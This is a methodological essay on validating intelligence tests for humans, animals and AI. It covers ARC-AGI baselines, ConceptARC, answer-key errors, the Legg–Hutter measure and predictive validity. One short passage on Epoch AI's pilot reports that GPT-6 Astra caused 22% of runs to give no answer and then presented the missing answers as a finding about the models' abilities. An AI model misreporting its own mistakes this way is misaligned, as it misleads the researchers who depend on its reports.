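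The sample also needs to be large. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) gives a rule of thumb that factor analysis needs at least ten subjects per question. A test with 22 questions would need 220 subjects, far more than a few dozen related models provide. Models also tend to have similar abilities. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) explains that this makes estimates of question difficulty unreliable, especially for easy questions that nearly every model gets right.

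### Whether to stop using human tests

Sühr and colleagues compare giving a human test to an AI system with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot had died. In their view, a human test can be invalid for a machine either because its questions relate differently to the property being measured than they do in humans, or because the machine doesn't have that property in the human sense. They therefore want researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and to develop tests specifically for AI.

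The argument that the same score can mean different things in a human and a machine is strongest for personality tests. If a model ticks "agree" beside a statement about being anxious, that doesn't show that it is anxious. When a system solves hard problems, we do learn that it can solve them, whatever kind of system it is. But without measurement invariance, we can't put its total score on the human scale or assume that it has the other abilities of people with that score.

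Sühr and colleagues criticize human tests, but they don't think machine results alone are enough either. Benchmark scores might agree only because they all reflect how much computation went into training each model. They write that a claim about machine intelligence needs strong correlations with indicators of the corresponding human trait, which requires evidence from people.

We think their conclusion is right for an IQ score alone but too broad for human tests in general. Results for individual questions can show where the comparison fails, as they did for the chatbots and diagrams.

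### Measuring generality without a population

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues offer a way to analyse a single subject without deciding which population it belongs to. They plot the share of questions that the subject solves at each level of difficulty. They call a subject fully general if it solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it. A subject that solves hard questions but fails easy ones is less general, even if both have the same total score.

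If ψ(h) is the share of questions of difficulty h that the subject solves, then

$$\text{capability } \Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh \qquad \text{spread } S = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}$$

Capability is the area under the curve. Spread measures how far the curve is from a sharp drop, and generality is 1/S. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use a normalised version that runs from −1 to 1. Here are three invented subjects on a test with difficulties from 0 to 10:

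| What the subject solves | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5, nothing harder | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Half the questions at every level | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Nothing up to 5, everything harder | 5 | 7.07 | −1 |

For the middle subject, the integral of h × 0.5 from 0 to 10 is 25, so the spread is √(2 × 25 − 5²) = 5. All three subjects would get the same total if the questions were evenly spread across the levels, but only the first subject's total shows which questions it can solve.

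The researchers applied this to letter series from the C-test, comparing 48 people with 12 programs. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that fitted that pattern but failed simple ones that didn't, much as Sanghi's program did well on some IQ tests and badly on others. MagicHaskeller, a system its designers had not built for letter series, was near the middle of the human range on both measures.

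In another comparison, people, macaques and image-recognition networks identified distorted pictures of objects. People had the highest generality. People and macaques were always more than 60% correct on the easiest pictures, but none of the networks was consistently above that level. Ten rats that had to remember up to 72 smells had low generality (0.28 on average), because the number of smells poorly predicted whether a rat would succeed.

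Low generality can mean that the subject is a specialist or that the difficulty scale doesn't suit it. The choice of scale matters for machines too. When the researchers analysed 419 programs that classify iris flowers, average generality was 0.75 with one measure of difficulty and 0.84 with another. More capable programs tended to be less general under the first measure and slightly more general under the second. Human results would be a particularly bad basis for a machine's difficulty scale, because a machine could look like a specialist merely by failing different questions than people do.

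The metric also can't make up for a narrow set of tasks. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed 140 exercises from a trial that compared people with Q-learning. This was apparently the Λone trial, in which twenty subjects did seven exercises each. People and Q-learning had similar capability, and Q-learning scored higher on generality. It coped fairly evenly with the exercises up to its limit, but every exercise involved following Good and avoiding Evil around a small board.

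## Deciding whether a surprising result counts against the test or for the machine

If a language model scores as high as most people on a test of reasoning, either the test is flawed or the model reasons about as well as they do. The score alone is not enough to tell which.

When people failed to beat Q-learning on Λone, researchers could blame the test because they had strong independent reasons to expect people to win. Nobody has equally strong independent reasons to expect a particular result from a new language model, since the test was supposed to establish how intelligent the model is.

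Researchers can't rely on a fixed policy to decide whether a surprising pass counts against the test or for the machine. If they reject every test that a machine passes, no machine can ever show that it is intelligent, but if they accept every pass, they have to credit Sanghi's 960-line program with roughly average human intelligence.

A critic who doubts a surprising result should name a rival explanation, such as memorised answers, and then find a new test on which that explanation and real ability predict different results. Saying only that the machine "doesn't really understand" isn't specific enough to check by experiment. If the machine passes the new test, the critic should give up that explanation, though another may still be right.

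### Clever Hans as a model

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. As *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recounts, observers first suspected his trainer of secretly giving him the answers. But Hans could still perform when the trainer was absent, and a 1904 study concluded that his abilities were genuine.

That check had ruled out only one rival explanation. Pfungst tested another by using questioners who didn't know the answer. If Hans could add, he should still have succeeded, but he failed, as a horse that reads faces would. Hans could read Pfungst's face even when Pfungst tried to keep it still, so the signals were probably involuntary. Pfungst only had to show that Hans's performances were no evidence that horses can count, not that horses can't.

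Control experiments can have flaws of their own. In a 2007 study, babies watched a puppet struggle to climb a hill while one puppet pushed it up and another pushed it down. The babies then usually reached for the helper, which suggested that they prefer helpful behaviour. In 2012, other researchers noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top. When they varied the bouncing, babies preferred whichever puppet had appeared with it. The first study's lead author replied in 2015 that the 2012 puppet shows may have hidden what the climber was trying to do. Thirty-seven laboratories later repeated the original study and reported in 2024 that they had found no significant preference for the helper. Melanie Mitchell, who recounts the dispute, thinks such exchanges are far too rare in AI research.

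### Right answers from unintended rules

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People see colours, but AI models usually receive digits, with 1 for blue, 2 for red and so on. In late 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 solved 88% of a set of 100 puzzles.

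A rival explanation is that models exploit accidental patterns in the digits instead of reasoning about objects and shapes. To look for evidence of this, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. They used ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 tasks about 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". People easily outscored the programs of the time when *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced the set, and a large gap remained between people and GPT-4 in Mitchell's *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023).

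By 2025 o3 had closed the gap, at least when it received the tasks as digits. The models in the table used a medium amount of reasoning and could run Python code. The last column covers only tasks the subject got right. In that column, the models received the tasks as digits and people saw them as pictures.

| | Correct grids, from digits | Correct grids, from pictures | Stated the intended rule |
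|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 80.3% |
| People | Not tested | 73% | 91.1% |

In one task, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the digit that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but produced the wrong grid. In another task, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude listed the least frequent digits in ascending order and chose the second, which happened to be right. People looking at pictures couldn't have used either rule, because they never saw the digits.

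The human figure of 91.1% leaves out the 19% of people's correct answers whose rule the researchers couldn't classify. If none of those people had the intended rule in mind, the true figure would be 74%, about level with o3. That extreme is unlikely, but the human lead is less certain than it looks in the table. The models' stated rules are a reasonable guide to what they did, since they matched the models' grids in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined.

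Beger and colleagues don't call the unintended rules incorrect. A few examples usually fit more than one rule, and finding an unusual one that fits takes some ability. Their result is therefore better evidence that the models don't use humanlike concepts than that they aren't intelligent.

With pictures, accuracy instead understated how often o3 found the intended rule. o3 stated the rule on 40% of tasks but drew the correct grid on only 29%. It often misjudged the size of the grid, so its score partly reflected poor vision.

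### Changing the symbols

If models depend on the digits, replacing the digits should lower their accuracy. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the public ARC puzzles with symbols in place of digits, so that 0 became an exclamation mark and 1 a question mark. Its accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, it fell from about 23% to between 13% and 17%.

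So the digits mattered, but GPT-5.2 still kept more than four-fifths of its score on the original puzzles. If that score had depended entirely on familiar digits, it would have fallen much further. Unusual symbols may also be harder for a model to read, so part of the fall may have nothing to do with reasoning. Shuffling the digits, so that 1 means red and 2 means blue, would be a cleaner test because the characters would stay familiar.

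Martha Lewis and Mitchell dealt with this problem by testing people as well as GPT models on letter puzzles with altered alphabets. They were following up a 2023 report that GPT-3 beat or nearly matched people on four sets of analogy problems. Only the GPT models did much worse on the altered puzzles, so these were probably not simply harder. Lewis and Mitchell also altered problems about digit patterns and stories, and people coped better than the models in most of those cases too.

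The ConceptARC and GPT-3 results come from old models. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested newer open-weight models on 1,600 new tasks about the same 16 concepts in *ConceptARC at Scale*. Each task had ten test grids that followed one rule. They scored the grids the models produced but not the rules the models stated. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of tasks but all ten in only 23%.

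A model that had found the right rule should have been more consistent, though it is hard to say how much more. Someone who understood every rule but made mistakes on 5% of grids would get all ten grids right in only about 60% of tasks (0.95¹⁰). Testing people on these tasks would give a realistic standard for consistency.

The reasoning models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023, but only 31% on the new tasks. The models may have seen the old tasks in training, or the new ones may be harder. If people who had seen neither set scored about the same on both, exposure during training would be the more likely explanation.

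### What a human score of 100% meant

ARC now has three versions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs them, has published a near-perfect human score for each, but these scores measure different things.

| | Published human score | What it means | How ordinary people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 98% | One person's score on 100 private puzzles | 64% on public puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 100% | At least two people solved each puzzle | About 50% on the puzzles used to rank models |
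| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 100% | At least two people completed each game | Completed 42% of attempts at the public games |

The 64% for ARC-AGI-1 comes from a separate study of online workers. The early version of o3 scored well above those workers but below the 98%, so whether it had outperformed people depended on which group it was compared with.

*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* gives the calculation behind the second row. About nine or ten people attempted each puzzle and an average of 4.8 solved it, so the average person scored 53% at most. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that o3 scored only 3% in May 2025, far below that level. GPT-5.2 later reached 52.9%, roughly matching the average participant, while the leaderboard still showed it 47 points behind people.

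ARC-AGI-3 replaced puzzles with small games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that ten members of the public tried each game at a testing centre, and that a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level. The 42% in the table is calculated from ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which lists 145 completions in 342 attempts at the 25 public games. The private games used for scoring models are harder.

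Even a game that only 10% of people can complete has a fair chance of qualifying. The probability that at least two out of ten people complete it is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} - 10 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{9} \approx 26\%$$

The human 100% therefore shows that no game is beyond everyone. It doesn't show that a typical person can complete them all.

### The gap in March 2026

The leading models scored 0.5% or less when ARC-AGI-3 appeared. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out, this was on a different scale from the human 100%. A machine's score on each level depends on how many actions it needs:

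$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here a is the machine's number of actions, and h is the human baseline for that level. ARC Prize first set h to the second-best person's number of actions, and later to the median among people who finished the level. A machine that finishes with twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that doesn't finish scores zero.

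The models' failure was still real. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human, so any level it finishes earns at least (1/5)², or 4%. A model that scores 0.5% overall therefore finished at most about an eighth of the levels, with later levels counting for more, as they do in the scoring.

The selection of games guaranteed a high human figure, as a forum critic, momom2, pointed out. The critic called the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for models "basically p-hacking", which means choosing an analysis to get a striking result. That seems too harsh, because ARC Prize published its rules and the models did finish very little.

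An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. People and a machine each solve 60 out of 100 puzzles, and 36 of these are the same puzzles, the overlap expected by chance. If the tester keeps the 60 that people solved, people score 100% and the machine 60%. If the tester keeps only the 24 that people solved and the machine didn't, the scores are 100% and 0%. Keeping only the 24 that the machine solved and people didn't would reverse those scores.

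ARC Prize aims for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Such tasks are good for finding abilities that machines still lack, but they exaggerate the overall difference between machines and people. To measure that difference, a tester should choose tasks by a rule that ignores who can solve them. If the tester instead selects tasks that people have solved, a new group should provide the human baseline, because some of the first group's successes were luck.

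### When machines passed ARC-AGI-3

The gap lasted about six months. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's results table lists November scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for a Google model and 97.7% for an Anthropic model.

The human baseline supports a stronger conclusion here than it did in March. ARC Prize had chosen the games because people could complete them, so the choice of games can't explain why a machine did well. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average. The baseline was fairly demanding because it excluded everyone who failed to finish the level.

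Which setup is fairer depends on how the test should treat memory. Under the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI had already objected to the standard setup when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. GPT-6 Astra's results support the objection. Its standard scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much it reasoned, while its adapted scores were all above 96%. People taking the test could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, so the adapted setup matches their conditions better. The standard setup makes sense if the test should also measure how well a model keeps notes.

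Training on similar games is the most serious rival explanation. The foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions, because a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them. As evidence, it cites Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used ARC's colour code in its reasoning although nobody had mentioned ARC or the code. The foundation also found that preparing for particular games can have very narrow effects. With software that other researchers had built around a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

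ARC Prize deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, which makes narrow preparation less useful. Researchers could also test GPT-6.2 Astra and a new group of people on games in an unfamiliar format, perhaps without grids. If the model has a general ability to learn new games, it should still do about as well as people. If it has mainly learned the original format, its score should fall much further than theirs.

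Until someone runs such a test, the best conclusion is that these models learn unfamiliar grid games at least as efficiently as ordinary people. ARC Prize itself doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

### When the machine corrects the answer key

Human results become harder to use once machines outperform the people who write the test. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. They estimate that a world expert would need about a day or less for a typical calculation, but that no physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50.

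Astra's score was lower at first because several correct answers had been marked wrong. When the specialists looked again, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. Similarly, *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview found errors in the problems and official solutions of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, and that the researchers confirmed them.

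If the answer key is wrong on 5 of 50 problems, a perfect solver scores 90%, while a machine that repeats the examiners' mistakes scores 100%. As machines become more accurate, errors in the key account for a larger share of the marks they lose.

Checking only the answers that disagree with the key creates a bias, because it can raise the machine's score but never lower it. If the machine and the specialist made the same mistake, nobody would notice. Testers should also recheck a random sample of the answers that agree, ideally without telling the experts which answers came from the machine.

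A machine beating experts doesn't by itself discredit a test like this one, because we no longer have a good reason, independent of the test, to expect the experts to win. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. Nobody had solved these problems, so there are no human scores to compare with, but the agents also can't have memorised the solutions.

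People can still help validate the lower part of the scale. Specialists should outscore new graduate students on problems in their own field, and if they didn't, we would have reason to doubt that the problems measure skill in physics.

Even a perfect score would reflect only part of a physicist's work. Chandra and colleagues note that researchers also have to construct theories and choose which questions to ask. They have not measured how well current agents judge which problems are interesting, but in their experience the agents do it poorly. A test of that skill would need a standard other than an answer key, such as experts' ratings of proposed problems.

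### Choosing the next check

| Result | What it supports | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| People fail to beat a program that is clearly less intelligent | The test is flawed, or people misunderstood it | Explain the task, let people practise, and test them again |
| A machine matches people | Either real ability or a rival explanation | Name the rival and find a test on which the predictions differ |
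| The machine's score collapses without a suspected cue, but people's doesn't | The score came from the cue | Remove the cue from the test and look for similar ones |
| The score falls only partly | The cue explains some of the score at most | Find out whether the change made the task harder for other reasons |
| The score holds up | Real ability, as against that rival | Test the next most plausible rival |
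| The machine states the right rule but gives the wrong answer | Something else, such as poor vision, is hiding an ability | Change the format and test it again |
| The machine fails tasks chosen because people can solve them | The machine lacks something that some people can do | Try another setup, then tasks chosen without regard to who solves them |
| The machine disagrees with the answer key | Either could be wrong | Have experts recheck both disputed and agreed answers |

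## Whether a test can be validated without humans or animals

Testing people is slow and expensive, and animals can't answer written questions at all. Several ways of validating a test seem to avoid both.

### Starting from a definition

"Prime" has an exact definition, so a program that applies it correctly gives the right answer, and nobody needs to check that answer against the opinions of mathematicians. If intelligence had an equally good definition, a test that followed from it could be validated without human or animal scores.

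Legg and Hutter's formula is the best-known attempt, but its weights depend on the reference machine, the programming language that describes the environments. A theorem limits this dependence by showing that switching languages changes the length of each environment's shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so even with a 20-bit translator, a weight could change by a factor of about a million.

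Suppose a test has two environments. Sums rewards the subject for adding two numbers, and Maze rewards it for finding the exit. Suppose also that a language with built-in arithmetic can describe Sums in two bits and Maze in four, while a language with built-in maps needs four bits for Sums and two for Maze.

| | Reward in Sums | Reward in Maze | Score with the arithmetic language | Score with the map language |
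|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator program | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.0625 × 0.1 = **0.231** | 0.0625 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = **0.081** |
| Rat | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.0625 × 0.8 = **0.100** | 0.0625 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = **0.213** |

The ranking reversed even though neither subject behaved any differently. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer one language over the other. Believing that a rat is more intelligent than a calculator is a reason to prefer the language that ranks the rat higher, but that belief comes from outside the definition.

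Weights can also reverse real rankings. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the whole index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version.

*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2009) proves that the choice of programming language can make a score depend almost entirely on one environment. For any environment, such as noughts and crosses, Hibbard constructs a language in which the one-symbol program "1" produces that environment and every other useful program begins with a long string of zeros. The chosen environment then has a weight of 1/2. If the others need eleven zeros, their weights add up to at most 1/2,048, so the same formula now tests almost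 nothing but noughts and crosses.

Hibbard also considers giving equal weight to all finite environments of the same size that never return to an earlier state. Every agent then gets the same score. Suppose an agent presses left or right three times, and every pattern of which button gives a reward is equally likely. If left gave the reward the first two times, half of the remaining patterns reward left next and half reward right, so the agent has learned nothing useful. Learning improves an agent's score only if the test gives more weight to environments whose past helps predict their future. Hibbard concludes that any definition of intelligence ultimately depends on intuitions people have developed by using their minds in the physical world.

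Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show what this means for AIXI, the theoretical agent that is supposed to get the highest possible score. In one of their environments, the agent's first action is to press one of two buttons, which brings either full reward forever or none. If the language gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. An AIXI designed for another language may press the wrong button and score near the bottom. With a suitable language, an agent that does nothing can come arbitrarily close to the top score. Leike and Hutter call this kind of intelligence score, which Hutter helped to invent, "entirely subjective".

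These languages are contrived, and a defender of the formula can reasonably ask for a natural one. Legg and Veness got much the same order of agents when they varied the settings of their test, so ordinary languages may well produce the same order when agents differ greatly. But which languages count as natural is hard to define mathematically. Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller, which ranked languages by how easily they can be used to simulate one another and failed because the ranking never stabilizes. Requiring a short translator to some standard language doesn't solve the problem, because the standard must still be chosen.

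Hibbard recommends an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, since numbers describe most of the physical world. The advice is sensible, but it fits the test to the world that people and animals live in, and the obvious way to check that fit is to test some of them.

A defender could also stipulate a language. The scores would then measure intelligence under that language by definition, but the defender would still need evidence that this is what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. Legg and Hutter seem to accept this, since they mention in the formula's favour that it ranks simple learning algorithms sensibly.

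### Measuring predictions instead of rewards

Gamez (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, thinks rewards are the wrong thing to measure. Two agents may form equally good plans for moving a heavy rock, but only the stronger one gets the reward. He proposes measuring how accurately a system predicts its own future states, such as its sensor readings. A person, a dog and a simple robot in the same room sense different things, so it would be unfair to mark the person on predicting smells or the dog on colours it can't see.

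For each prediction, Gamez compares the predicted probabilities p with the actual probabilities q:

$$\text{match} = 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

If a robot always finds a wall at a certain spot and predicts one with probability 0.9, the match between its prediction and what it finds is 0.77. Gamez adds up the matches, multiplies the total by a measure of the predictions' complexity, and gives less credit for environments that resemble each other.

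A robot that knows nothing and gives the wall a probability of 0.5 still scores 0.46. Gamez acknowledges that guessing earns marks and suggests subtracting them. He also describes a worse case, in which a program could get a very large score by creating many variables, adding one to each at every step, and predicting them all perfectly. Gamez treats this as a fault in the measure, presumably because nobody thinks such a program is intelligent, so he is in effect making a known-groups comparison.

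His only experiment tracked how one simple agent's score changed as it explored mazes. The experiment shows that the calculation is feasible on a small scale, but it can't show that the measure works across people, animals and machines, because no person or animal took part.

### Predicting results outside the test

Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that an employer who hires people based on a test with wooden blocks needs no theory of intelligence. A company choosing an AI model doesn't need one either. It needs predictive validity, which Caban (2026) describes in *Measurement Without Validity* as a score's ability to predict performance in real use.

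Epoch AI has begun to collect the data for such a check. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe tasks from the organisation's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. They mark a model's output against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet, and only a score of 100% would mean the model could take over the task. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that six models attempted 11 tasks in October 2026, and that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%.

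Many benchmarks would miss this kind of failure. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much the models it was studying could write, so 22% of runs gave no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models' abilities.

In November, Epoch AI tested six models again, this time including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index.

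So a record score on the index doesn't mean that a model can do this work unaided. The index might still predict which models do it better, but checking that would require many models and more than 11 tasks. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the average difference over 11 tasks is 30/√11, or about 9 points, so even a 15-point gap could be luck.

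The tester also has to choose which work to include, much as someone has to choose the reference machine, and the result depends on that choice. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, so a software company might do better with a lower-ranked model.

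Even excellent predictions would only show that the index measures usefulness, and a more useful system can be less intelligent, as a spreadsheet is when compared with a chimpanzee in most offices. Gamez argues that IQ scores are plausible measures of human intelligence because they correlate with achievements such as advanced degrees and scientific careers. But people generally have to learn a great deal for themselves to achieve these things, whereas a developer can train a model on thousands of examples of the work used as the criterion. This training makes success at the work weaker evidence of intelligence, just as training on IQ tests makes a good score weaker evidence.

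This kind of validation still relies on people, since Epoch AI's standard is the work a human employee would have to deliver. The choice of tasks also affects how capable models appear. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it, so the remaining tasks understate how much of the work models can take over.

### Rating what each question demands

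Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, make predictions one question at a time. Their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), rates each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other minds. In one well-known puzzle, Sally looks for her marble where she left it because she doesn't know that Anne has moved it. The puzzle might be rated 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks this way.

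A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, as long as the question demands no higher level on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B's ability in natural science was 4.3. It got 62% of the relevant questions right, and adding many more copies of the hardest ones would lower that percentage below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. The ability also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, whereas the results of factor analysis can change whenever researchers add new models.

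Zhou and colleagues then trained a simple program to predict from the ratings whether a model would answer a question correctly, and compared it with two programs that used the question's text. Each figure in the table is the chance that a program gives a higher probability of a correct answer to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The figures are averages for 15 models, with more accurate models counting for more.

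| Questions to predict | From the ratings | From the text, with a retrained language model | From the text, with a simple summary of its words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to those in training | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings had their clearest lead on new benchmarks, where superficial features of the old questions are least likely to help. This is good evidence that the ratings capture much of what makes questions hard for language models, and no person or animal had to take the test. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same ratings to estimate a model's risk of failure before it answers.

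The evidence for each individual scale is weaker. The predictor uses all the ratings together, along with how easy the answer is to guess, and some of the scales are strongly correlated. So the "logical reasoning" scale might improve its predictions mainly because it tracks something other than logical reasoning.

The scales draw on research about people, animals and AI. Five people also served as judges, and the ratings they agreed on were close to GPT-4o's (average correlation 0.86), so people can understand the scales. But nobody has shown that a level-4 question is harder for people than a level-3 one, or that an ability of 4.3 means the same thing in a person as in Llama. To find out, researchers would have to give people the questions.

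### Tests built only for AI

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to design tests specifically for AI. One advantage is that researchers can build their own known groups. Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model on the same text, but adds the test questions to one copy's text. If only that copy scores well, the test mostly measures memorisation. A comparison with people could hardly isolate the cause as well, because people and models differ in many ways at once.

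Programs that obviously lack an ability can also help check a test of it. Caban cites a study of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. That result is enough to show, without testing any humans, that something is wrong with those tasks.

Without humans or animals, positive evidence that a test measures intelligence is harder to get. The builder can show that training on the questions doesn't inflate the scores and that idle programs fail, but also needs pairs of subjects that people already agree differ in intelligence. Among machines, the undisputed pairs are mostly crude, such as a leading language model and a program that does nothing, and even a typing test could rank those correctly.

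A test for AI alone can still support the claim that a new model plans better than its predecessor, or that it will probably succeed on a certain kind of question. Many builders need nothing more, and they could avoid most of the difficulty by calling the result a planning score. They then couldn't claim that the model is more or less intelligent than a person or a rat. A universal test must support such comparisons because its purpose is to put all three on one scale.

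### Whether human strengths become the standard

Some critics object that comparing machines with people is anthropocentric. Gamez imagines a machine that analyses biological data extremely well but can't solve a Raven's matrix, a common IQ puzzle made of shapes. He thinks calling the machine unintelligent for that reason would be "extremely anthropocentric". He doubts that adding animals would help. Pigeons navigate better than people, so a fair test would have to include navigation, and a tester who added tasks to suit every species would end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks.

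Machines can differ greatly from people, which is a good reason not to treat human scores as the target, but validation uses those scores to check the test itself. The Λone experiment compared people with Q-learning to see whether the test could detect a large difference in intelligence that there was already good reason to believe in. Q-learning did not need to behave like a person for this. A machine can be very unlike people and still score far above them on a test that passes this check.

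The objection leaves a difficult case. When people failed to beat Q-learning, the researchers doubted the test. But if people lost to a program at finding patterns in a million genetic records, the test might be fine. A tester needs a reason other than human pride to treat these results differently.

A tester can look for the reason people lose to a machine by changing whatever might explain the loss. For example, if a test uses a million records, which nobody can read, the tester could give both sides fifty. If people then catch up, the original test was largely measuring how much data a subject can take in, and the tester can decide whether that belongs in the construct. The amount of data is a much less likely explanation in Λone's case, because its boards had at most nine cells.

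Testing several kinds of subject also makes a bias toward humans easier to notice. If pigeons do badly even on the navigation tasks, the tester should suspect that the screen or the controls suit people better. But comparisons with people and animals can't show whether the test still works for machines far more capable than all of them. For those machines, testers have to rely on other evidence, such as whether the scores still predict success on new problems.

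### Whether the expected order assumes the answer

The charge of circularity is more serious. If a tester keeps only the tests on which people beat Q-learning, those tests can't provide independent evidence that people are more intelligent than Q-learning.

A tester can assume very little about how the test-takers rank and still learn a lot. Suppose adults, pigeons, a new language model, Q-learning and a random program all take a test. There are 5! = 120 possible rankings. Requiring adults to beat Q-learning, and Q-learning to beat the random program, leaves 20 of these. The pigeons and the language model can still place anywhere, including above the adults. The tester shouldn't fix their places in advance, because experts disagree on how to rank species and the language model's intelligence is what the test is supposed to measure.

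People could tell by touch that boiling water is hotter than ice, so they would have rejected a thermometer that gave the opposite result. Once thermometers got such plain cases right, people could use them to correct their sense of touch. A deep cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but a thermometer shows that its temperature hardly changes. In the same way, Binet's scale relied on teachers' opinions at first but could later be used to correct them.

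The analogy with thermometers makes intelligence tests look slightly better supported than they are. Physicists eventually explained what thermometers measure, but no theory yet explains what intelligence tests measure across people, animals and machines. A new test should therefore have a lot of support before its results overturn a firm belief.

Circularity becomes a practical danger when a builder keeps revising a test until the expected order appears. Suppose a worthless test has a 30% chance of putting people ahead of Q-learning. If the builder tries ten independent versions, the chance that at least one of them does so is

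$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%$$

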